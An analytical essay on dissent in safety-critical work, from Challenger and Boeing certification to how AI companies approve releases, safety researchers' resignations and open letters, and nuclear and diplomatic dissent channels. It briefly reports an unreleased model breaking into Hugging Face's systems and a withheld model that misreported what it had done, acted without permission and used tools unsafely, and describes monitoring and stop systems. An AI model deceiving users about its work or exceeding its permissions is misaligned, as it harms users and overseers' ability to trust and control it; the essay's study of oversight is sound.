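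McDonald's later testimony had more effect. He told a closed hearing of the commission that Thiokol had recommended against launching below 53 degrees, after a NASA official had left this out. Thiokol demoted him. According to Michigan Public's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021), a congressman then introduced a resolution threatening to bar the company from future NASA contracts. Thiokol relented, made McDonald a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints, authority he had not had before the accident killed seven people. The new joints worked when the shuttle flew again in 1988.

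The commission also recommended changes to the roles themselves. It wanted a safety office reporting directly to NASA's administrator, recordings of readiness reviews, and a policy on who could impose and remove launch constraints. NASA later added formal rules for dissent, and none of these changes required people in McDonald's position to be braver.

### Boeing's certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every design and every aircraft, so it authorises certain Boeing employees, called unit members, to do some of the checking on its behalf. A unit member ought to judge an aircraft as the FAA would, and she probably knows it better than a government inspector could. But Boeing pays her, and her colleagues want to deliver the aircraft.

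After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US House transportation committee published an internal Boeing survey in its 2020 report. Of the certifiers who responded in 2016, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of Boeing's unit members, and about a third described similar problems. These figures can't show how many certificates were wrong, because people can resist pressure, and those who felt it may have been more likely to respond. The 29 per cent is still alarming, because the FAA depends on these people to tell it when something is wrong.

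In December 2020 Congress made it illegal for supervisors at aircraft manufacturers to interfere with unit members. Interference includes threats and harassment, but also giving a unit member other duties that conflict with certifying. Under a law like this, a manager who made the release engineer responsible for both the tests and the delivery date might be breaking the law by that assignment alone. The 2020 law also requires the FAA to approve each unit member, whom Boeing could previously appoint itself.

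The evidence since then is mixed. An expert panel ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who is laid off first. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of 3.1 million dollars for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one case, the FAA said, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had already found did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

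So the law didn't end the pressure, but it let the regulator punish the company for it without waiting for a crash. That is a considerable improvement on McDonald's position, although $3.1 million is a small sum for a company whose airliners each sell for many times as much.

### Error budgets

McDonald and the Boeing unit member each had to say no to people who were waiting for a yes. Software companies have found a way to spare people some of this. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, popularised the *error budget*, the amount of failure that a service may have over a given period:

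Error budget = 1 − reliability target

If the target is 99.9 per cent, the service may fail for 0.1 per cent of the time, so the budget for thirty days is 43.2 minutes. A target of 99.99 per cent would allow only 4.32 minutes. The team subtracts each outage from the budget, and developers may release new versions while some of it remains. Once it runs out, releases stop until the service is back within its target, usually with an exception for urgent repairs and security fixes.

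If one bad release takes a service down for 30 minutes and another takes it down for 15 a week later, the total of 45 minutes is 1.8 more than the budget, so the next release has to wait. The engineer who stops it doesn't need to show that it will fail, and she doesn't need much courage, because anyone can do the subtraction. The developers and engineers already had their argument when they set the target, at a time when no launch was imminent. The developers also have a reason to test more carefully, since their mistakes use up the budget.

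The release engineer could ask her managers for a similar rule. If customers lost more than a set number of hours in a quarter to faults in rushed releases, the next version would wait for the full fifteen days of tests. Managers who think the five-day deadline is harmless should have little objection, because if they are right, it will never delay a release. She would still have to keep track of exceptions to the rule. In Google's published sample policy, disputes go to the chief technology officer, so at least everyone knows who made the exception.

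Error budgets suit outages because minutes of downtime are easy to count, similar to one another and mostly recoverable. The hazards of an AI model usually lack these features. Twenty-nine days without an incident don't make up for one serious break-in by a model. If a model deceives its users without anyone noticing, the company won't subtract the deception from the budget.

Safety engineers have methods for comparing unlike failures. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes one called failure mode and effects analysis. A team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detection, then multiplies the three scores to set priorities. But a catastrophic, very unlikely failure with scores of 10, 1 and 3 and a minor, fairly common one with 2, 5 and 3 both get 30. A company that stopped releases only above 30 would not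 stop a release for either. In 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who managed such risks at six companies. They found that methods like this could give useful structure but were hard to adopt because of the industry's fast pace.

AI companies can still agree on rules in advance without deciding how much harm to allow. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one that OpenAI introduced for its internal work. When monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have thirty minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Thiokol's managers, by contrast, used their half hour to find reasons to go ahead. Someone still has to judge whether an alert is false, possibly with an expensive training run waiting,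 but the teams are now expected to stop if they are in doubt.

### How AI companies approve releases

In 2024 some of OpenAI's testers were in a similar position to the release engineer. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had given them about a week to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks before its release in May, and had sent out invitations to the launch party before they finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The report suggests that the testers would have found it hard to move the date whatever their results, though it doesn't show that GPT-4o was dangerous.

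By the following year, OpenAI had formally separated certifying that a model is safe to release from deciding whether to release it. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards before recommending whether a release is safe enough. Leadership can therefore overrule a recommendation against release.

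The events of 2026 showed that public release was too late for the main decision. In July an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. Staff may also work with a model long before customers do. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a report that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their most advanced internal models could be released safely.

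OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a three-stage system. In the research stage, the company trains and tests a model in isolated environments. Its employees then use the model for practical work, and finally the company makes it available outside. A model needs a safety review before each move to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may review these determinations, and the board committee may oversee them. The word "may" is important because a reviewer who sees only the cases that others choose to send up can miss the one that matters, as Thomas did at the Kennedy Space Center.

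OpenAI is also introducing *safety cases*, which its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. Other safety-critical industries already use them. A safety case requires someone to argue that going ahead is safe, which puts the burden of proof back where Thiokol's engineers thought it belonged. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and expects difficulty making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. An argument that one model is safe may therefore not hold for the next.

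OpenAI has partly automated the step between approving research work and running it. Raj (2026) describes the system, Control Room, in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Each job gets an identification number, which the software running the model checks before producing any output. If a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room records the job as terminated and refuses its later requests. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also stops if Control Room fails.

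This is a useful fix for stop orders that nobody carries out, but it helps less with bad approvals. A job with a weak but approved safety case will run until something raises an alarm, just as Challenger's countdown went ahead after Kilminster signed the approval.

The best evidence that someone at OpenAI can stop a release is the company's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

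Here the testers' findings prevailed over the release plan, the opposite of what happened at Thiokol. But this wasn't a very hard test of the testers' independence. OpenAI had released the previous model less than a month earlier, so it already had a recent product to sell, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the new one would not have been good for users. A harder test would be a model that customers would love and only the testers distrusted.

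Other leading companies have also separated certifying from deciding, but they put different people in charge. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision when a model might have reached a dangerous level of capability. If they decided to go ahead, they first had to send the decision and the report behind it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 left the equivalent decision to an "appropriate corporate governance body", so it is hard for an outsider to know whom to ask. Both companies have revised these documents several times, and the people named as deciding may change sooner than the separation between certifying and deciding.

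Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing also takes place inside the companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that give outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to OpenAI's models, training data and researchers. OpenAI can't demote these assessors as Thiokol demoted McDonald, and they will publish reports, but neither fact gives them the power to stop a release. In the same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid development before safety. If that is true, everyone who writes or reviews a safety case faces that pressure, however good the procedure is.

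All these companies write down mostly the reasons for going ahead, as Thiokol did. Kilminster's fax gave the managers' reasons and left out the engineers' opposition. William Lucas, Marshall's director, saw the fax on the morning of the launch and took it to mean that the temperature didn't matter. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers were almost all against flying.

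Someone who reviews models at an AI company and is worried about her role could therefore start with a fairly small request. She could ask that any unresolved objection go to the decider with the safety case, in the objector's own words, and that the decider write down the reasons for going ahead anyway. The reviewer would not gain a veto, and the company could still release on schedule. But nobody who approved the release could later say they hadn't known about the objection, as four officials did after the Challenger disaster.

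## Safety researchers inside AI companies

A reviewer who gets her objection to the person who makes the decision has improved how her company approves models. But many safety researchers at AI companies have larger worries, such as how fast the company trains new models or which customers it serves, and their jobs usually give them no formal part in those decisions.

### What the job is for

AI companies hire safety researchers to find out how models could cause harm and make that harm less likely. One researcher might test whether a model deceives its users, while another looks for a training method that makes it more honest. When they succeed, the company also has a better product. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017,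 hoping to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT, whose success set off much of the present race between companies.

There is nothing wrong in itself with safety work that helps a company sell its product. A release engineer's tests help her company sell software, and its customers are better off for them. But a safety researcher has a problem if she thinks her company shouldn't be building its next model yet, because her work makes that model easier to sell. Her presence also reassures regulators and customers and helps the company hire. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports an OpenAI investor's view that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep their best researchers. A company can therefore find a safety team worth paying for even if nobody acts on the team's findings.

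A safety researcher's role duty is to study and improve the models the company gives her. Her ideal duty is harder to state, because people disagree about what the role is for. If its purpose is to make this company's models safer, she can do the job well at almost any speed of development. If its purpose is to protect people from dangerous AI, she may do everything the company asks and still fail, because a method that makes today's model safe enough to sell may lead to a more dangerous one sooner. OpenAI encourages the second view by stating that its mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity.

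### Conditions a researcher might contest

A say over release may come too late, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so a researcher should ask for one before training begins and before her colleagues start using a model. She also needs access to unreleased models. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are far more powerful than the ones the companies sell, so without access she is studying the less dangerous ones.

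Freedom to publish matters because outsiders can't check a company's assurances if its researchers are allowed to describe only their successes. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it was for highly capable AI, said he left in October 2024 partly because of limits on what he could publish.

A team also needs resources, and it needs to keep existing. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by company co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups, saying this would integrate safety more deeply into its research. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety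 had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported soon afterwards, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received its promised share.

Many critics saw the two departures as a rebuke to OpenAI's leaders, according to The Spokesman-Review. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left because he had lost hope that the company would act responsibly, joined other current and former staff in asking for a "right to warn" the public. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise of a fifth of the computing power it owned in 2023, that amount would have become a small fraction of the total once the company had bought many times more.

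OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is a less serious case. The company created it in September 2024, under Joshua Achiam, to help staff and the public understand its mission. The newsletter Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the six- or seven-person team and made Achiam chief futurist. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation. Since the team worked mostly on communication, outsiders can infer little from its closure about how much safety research OpenAI does.

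A safety team's work can continue after the team is dissolved, and researchers who move to product teams may catch problems earlier. But they lose their own budget and a manager whose job is to argue for them. A researcher who wants to spend a month on an unlikely hazard then has to persuade a manager who has a launch date to meet. Before accepting a promise of resources, a researcher would do well to ask who can dissolve the team and whether they would have to give reasons.

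### Turner and Google's military contract

Alexander Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent the first months of 2026 trying to change what Google would sell to the US government. He writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he began after officers of the Department of Homeland Security killed at least two people in January. He learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He wrote to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who suggested that he email the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Google Cloud (Thomas Kurian). By Turner's account, none of the three replied.

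By late February the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to permit "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop the limits in its contract on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk. Turner organised a petition asking Dean to stop any Google deal that crossed similar limits, and about 250 colleagues signed within a day or two. Turner had concluded that Google wouldn't much mind losing a hundred ordinary engineers but couldn't do without Dean. Dean had also signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

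Turner then took holiday to write a 25-page proposal. It would have required appropriate human control over each use of force and stopped customers from using Google's AI to profile people who weren't already under investigation. A seven-member body would report to the chief scientist and advise on military contracts. Google could override its advice, but its AI staff would learn of any override from a yearly report. Turner gave two of the seven seats to the cloud division and capped delays at ten days, so that the people selling the contracts would have less to object to. This was a very careful form of contesting, because it offered the executives something they could adopt and left the final decision with them.

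Over lunch in March, Turner suggested that Dean head the new body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. In April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Neither answered at first, but one later referred him to subordinates, who liked the proposal but said he wouldn't hear back for months. Google signed a contract before the end of April. According to press reports that Turner quotes, the contract permits "any lawful government purpose". It also says the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful government decisions. Turner regards these limits as non-binding. He resigned without another job to go to.

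Other sources support several parts of Turner's account. The New York Times reported the petition, and other journalists reported the contract's terms. TechRadar describes the resignation of René Mayrhofer, a Google security director who wrote to colleagues that management had "lost its moral compass". But Turner is the only source for the unanswered emails, the fate of the proposal and the managers' assurances that Google would never sign such a deal. He avoids quoting private conversations and tells readers to discount his descriptions of them, since they can't check them.

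In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, reasoning that a threat would have produced at least some binding limits. This inference is weak, since Pichai might have refused. Dean left Google in August, several weeks after the essay first appeared, but Turner acknowledges that no public information connects Dean's departure with the contract.

Google's managers told staff that providing commercial models on industry-standard terms was a responsible way to support national security. An interviewer asked Hassabis about the promise, made when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, that the military would not use DeepMind's technology. Hassabis replied that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with governments. He also said that Google's principles had not changed and had always required benefits to substantially outweigh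 the risk of harm. Turner correctly points out that Google's 2018 principles ruled out weapons altogether and that Hassabis co-wrote the 2025 announcement that removed the ban. A company may have good reasons to revise its principles, but employees can't argue with those reasons if their leaders deny that anything has changed.

The campaign may have delayed the deal. In March Dean and other Google researchers signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, and Turner had recruited nearly half of the signers from DeepMind. The New York Times then reported that the brief had added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google. Turner also had trouble finding someone with the authority to decide. An engineer later told Fortune (2026) that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, so Hassabis may have had less power than his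 title suggested when Turner made a last appeal to him.

Turner's job did not involve military contracts, and any citizen could have made most of his arguments, but one came directly from his field. Researchers look for signs of deception in the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. Turner expects that nobody with the right training would read that reasoning on an isolated military network. This argument appears only in an appendix to his essay, although executives would have found it harder to dismiss as politics because a safety researcher is the right person to raise it.

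### Resigning and speaking out

Two researchers with quite different aims left other companies in the same week of February 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) presented such departures as people walking away from building the industry's guardrails. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a farewell letter saying that the world was in peril and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He didn't ask Anthropic for any particular change. *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (Axios, 2026) adds that he was leaving partly to write poetry.

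Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, a decision she objected to in The New York Times. People tell the chatbot about their illnesses and marriages, and she feared that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what they had confided. Unlike Sharma's letter, which gave his employer nothing definite to answer, her article proposed alternatives that OpenAI could have accepted, such as using income from business customers to pay for free access. OpenAI, which had promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, went ahead with the test.

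Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had far more effect. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching how to train models, so he wasn't strictly a safety researcher. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing anyway, on the theory that no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

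Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers only have methods that can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. He also said that employees worried more the more senior they were. Both men kept their jobs after making these statements.

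Their statements probably did as much as Coxon's to make people listen. A company can suggest that someone who has left is disgruntled or never understood the plan, but it is much harder to say that about the people in charge of the work, especially when they admit that their own research is behind. Coxon also made it easier for them to speak. The Irish Times, in a report from The New York Times, quotes an Anthropic employee's message that Coxon "took the group chat public". Within days, Julie Steele of OpenAI said that companies should slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he feared AI would kill everyone.

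That same week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk agreed, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Coxon was not solely responsible for these responses, because the July break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed researchers, and both companies had paused some of their work before he resigned. Development also continued. On 28 August, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

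### Collective efforts

Coxon, Hubinger, Achiam and Leike, who was by then at Anthropic, had all signed "Pacing the Frontier", the July statement on controlling the pace of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list, shows 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,300. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) quotes an early count that put the signers at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's and DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn's workforce figures.

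The signers had support from company leaders. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) names Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers, and Axios reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Signing should therefore have taken little courage, yet almost a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names. Some may have valued their privacy, and others may have doubted that their managers' approval would last.

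Nate Soares, who runs an institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, criticizes the statement's mild wording. He compares the situation to a bridge whose engineers disagree about whether it will probably collapse. Somebody would close the bridge immediately, he says, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising better commutes. Thezvi agrees that the statement understates the danger but thinks stronger language would have lost it important signatures.

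The compromise was probably worth making to get the signatures, because the statement was mainly useful for showing researchers at rival companies how many others shared their worry. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing. Some signers also described the conditions they work under. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint to prevent new risks every few months and will eventually meet problems that need more time. The release engineer has never told her managers anything similar about her fifteen days.

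The US government was less receptive. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September that America can't pause because China won't. His objection doesn't answer the statement, which called for international tools because no country wants to slow down alone.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff has the more practical aim of helping workers hold their own company to its safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced it two days after Coxon resigned. She told people thinking of leaving to also consider how they could use their leverage by staying. Holding a company to its commitments is a good aim because the company has already accepted the standard, so staff need only show that it has fallen short. The coalition had no published successes at its launch.

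More than two dozen sources told Mills that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had doubts in November about releasing their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to keep those models in-house, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Congressman Greg Casar as saying that the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. Because the sources were anonymous, outsiders can't tell how many worked on safety or whether they had first raised their concerns with the people in charge.

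### The dispute over staying

The main argument for staying is that insiders know more and can do more. They see models months before the public does, and an executive who ignores an outside critic may listen to a colleague. According to *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind, Hassabis came to a similar view about his own role after he tried and failed to negotiate a legally protected safety structure with Google. He decided it was better to earn Google's trust and be "at the table" when a safety question came up, since people who write rules years ahead will probably draw the lines in the wrong places.

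Turner thinks the military contract refutes this. He asks what safety-minded staff are steering if they couldn't win a single binding limit on the clearest question Google had ever faced. He adds that an employee who takes part in decisions feels the same pressure as a formal board would, but also owns shares in the company and has friends there, and nobody outside sees what he gives up. Staying can do further damage when someone has made a public pledge, because each broken pledge makes the next one less believable. Turner wants people who signed a pledge to explain how staying is consistent with it, admit that they no longer hold it, or leave.

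Turner's point about pledges is convincing, but one contract can't show that inside influence is worthless. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but Bloomberg later saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. If nobody had leaked those records, outsiders wouldn't have known that people inside the company had succeeded. Turner himself mentions the withdrawal and welcomes it.

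Successes of this kind are easy to miss, because a company that drops a plan after a private objection has little reason to announce it, and the person who objected may have promised to keep quiet. Resignations make news, but private failures also go unreported, such as when a researcher raises a concern twice and then gives up. Known cases therefore don't show how often staying works. An insider can't assume from this that her own influence is large, but she can check by asking which decisions in the past year would have gone differently without her.

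The other charge is that safety researchers speed up the race by making models more useful and helping persuade the public that somebody responsible is in charge. Coxon's description of Anthropic applies the argument "someone worse would replace me" to a whole company, but the argument is no more reliable for a company than for an individual.

This charge counts more heavily against some jobs than others. The company slows down a little when someone like Coxon stops training models, but if someone like Hubinger leaves, it may build the same model and know less about its faults. A safety researcher therefore has a better case for staying than a colleague who makes models more capable, provided that her work differs from his. It may not differ much if most of her findings end up as product improvements.

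### Whether policy is the researchers' business

Some people think researchers should leave company policy alone. Besides the authority objection, they can point out that an expert on deceptive models may know nothing about the laws of war. Curi quotes a source close to the Trump administration who said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader in policy, though a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Policymakers also complained to Curi that AI companies oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another.

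The researchers do seem to have influence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some of them had criticised. Staff say the researchers also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Much of the researchers' power comes from their scarcity. The most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that loses them may fall behind. But their power has limits. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

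When researchers use that scarcity as leverage, the symmetry objection applies to them too. Most people who admire Turner's plan to have Dean threaten to resign would be appalled if a few irreplaceable scientists threatened to leave unless OpenAI abolished its safety reviews. Both threats are permissible, but neither is evidence that the people making it are right.

Giving executives information is different, because it leaves the decision with them. A spokesperson told Curi that OpenAI welcomes internal debate, but that its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how quickly that technology is advancing. Safety researchers make many of those observations. If one of them finds that a model has begun to hide its reasoning, the result bears on whether the company should train the next model, and she would be doing her job badly if she didn't say so in her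 report.

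## How organisations make room for dissent

A safety researcher can report a worrying result and still change nothing if nobody at the company has to read her report and reply. Ceva and Bocchiola argue in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018) that reporting wrongdoing is a duty of office and belongs among an institution's ordinary practices of accountability. They think someone who reports wrongdoing as a lone act of dissent may deserve praise but wasn't obliged to do it.

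They argue that a public institution gives each official certain powers for a purpose, and that her colleagues can do their own jobs properly only if she uses those powers for that purpose. So officials owe one another an account of how they use their powers. If one official can't give a satisfactory account and a colleague who knows this keeps quiet, the institution can't correct itself. On this view, the duty to report comes from holding an office alongside other people, whether or not one contributed to the harm. It can therefore cover the accountant who hears about the missing tests as well as the engineer who signs. In Michael Davis's theory, by contrast, the duty depends on having contributed to the harm.

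Officials can hardly hold one another to account if their only way to raise a problem is to ring a journalist, so the institution has to provide safe ways of reporting and people who will respond. Ceva and Bocchiola's survey of the field, *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), contrasts views that treat whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience with views that treat it as an ordinary duty. In *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within*, Bocchiola and Ceva call the second kind a "normalized resort" to whistleblowing.

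*Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption* (2023) argues, in reply to a related theory, that disclosure should remain a last resort rather than become normal practice. That seems right for accusations, since colleagues who routinely accuse one another will soon stop sharing anything. It is less convincing for honest disagreement. An engineer who thinks five days of testing is not enough isn't accusing anyone of misconduct, and her colleagues rely on her judgement as much as on her honesty.

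Suppose her company adopts a dissent procedure. Any engineer may use working hours to write a one-page objection to a release rule, and a named manager must answer in writing within two weeks. The deadline is still five days, but her role has changed. Raising the missing tests used to be a favour to the customers that might annoy her boss. Now the company expects it of her, and she has less excuse for saying nothing. She can also easily answer the authority objection, because the people with authority over the calendar have asked to hear from her.

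### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has had a very detailed procedure of this kind. Staff who object to a draft can use its non-concurrence process. Once the agency has adopted a position, they can file a *differing professional opinion*. Under the rules in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023), which the agency has since revised, the second process had five steps:

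1. Almost any employee or contractor could file, normally after raising the matter informally. She had to state the position she disputed, how much it mattered for safety and what the agency should do instead.
2. A programme manager screened the filing and could try to settle the matter quickly by bringing the two sides together.
3. If that failed, a panel of about three experts reviewed it. The filer could suggest members, and the panel normally included one of her suggestions. Nobody on it was supposed to have authority over her. The panel first agreed a summary of her concerns with her.
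4. A senior manager read the panel's report, which did not bind him, and sent her a decision with reasons. The target for reaching this point was 135 working days, or about six months.
5. An employee who was still dissatisfied could appeal, usually to the agency's executive director for operations, who heads its staff.

Filing a dissent did not stop the work, and the person who filed it still had to carry out her tasks under the disputed decision, although senior officials could act at once if she had found an urgent danger. When the case closed, she could ask for the file to be published, and managers decided how much of it to release. Under the rules, the panel had to ignore her possible motives, and she could prepare her case as part of her regular duties.

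Michael Peck used the procedure in July 2013. He had been the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. New research suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than the earthquake its licence set as a design limit. Peck argued that the reactors should shut down until the operator showed that they met the licence. The agency replied that engineers had already checked the plant against stronger shaking from another fault, and that it was safe to run. A senior manager rejected Peck's opinion in May 2014. The Associated Press reported the dispute in August, before the agency published the file. The executive director rejected Peck's appeal in September, and the reactors kept running throughout the dispute.

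Peck got a panel, two reasoned decisions and a public record, which is far more than most employees get when they disagree with their employer. Anyone who thinks the agency was right about the faults can fairly call this a success. But part of the dispute was about which test the licence required, so Peck was asking the NRC to conclude that its own past decisions were wrong. The head of the NRC's staff made the final decision.

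The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025) reports that staff filed a total of 63 differing professional opinions from 2008 to mid-2025, fewer than four a year. They appealed 25 of the decisions, and one appeal led to a different outcome. The figures don't include how many filers won at the first stage, so they don't show how often dissent changed the agency's position.

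The agency used the success rate of appeals to justify abolishing them, which is a weak argument. One success in 25 might mean that the first decisions were nearly always right, or that senior managers nearly always support one another. Managers also probably take more care over decisions that their bosses may reread, and a count of successful appeals doesn't measure that benefit.

In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress had asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for changes, telling it to consider how to keep the effect of dissent on its schedules in proportion to the safety issue. *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the agency introduced a revised programme in March 2026 and now aims to finish a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 working days. It had tried the new approach on two objections to drafts, which took an average of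 7.5 working days, compared with 59 in the past. Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else until it is done.

Faster answers also help dissenters, since a reply that takes six months may come after the decision has taken effect. The riskier change is a screening tool that rates each issue's importance for safety. Under the 2025 plan, the agency records any issue rated low and closes it without further action. But people who file these opinions often disagree with the agency about that rating. If the tool had given Peck's concern a low score, the agency could have closed his case without a panel considering whether the score was right.

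### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department set up its Dissent Channel in the early 1970s, after many diplomats had failed to get a hearing for their doubts about the Vietnam War. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017) explains that the channel was meant for "well-thought-out dissent" that would not otherwise reach senior officials.

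American employees of the State Department may send a dissent message alone or with others. It goes to the Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's strategy office, which passes it to the secretary and a few other leaders. The department's rules have called for an acknowledgement within two working days and normally a substantive reply within 30 to 60. No independent panel reviews the message, and the sender can't appeal. The disputed policy continues in the meantime, and the exchange stays confidential.

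The Foreign Service Journal (2023) reports an average of almost nine dissent messages a year, with a record 33 in 1977. The Foreign Service Journal (2005) counted five or fewer senders that year and expressed concern that people had become reluctant to contradict the administration. The Congressional Research Service notes that many messages are classified, so all such counts are rough.

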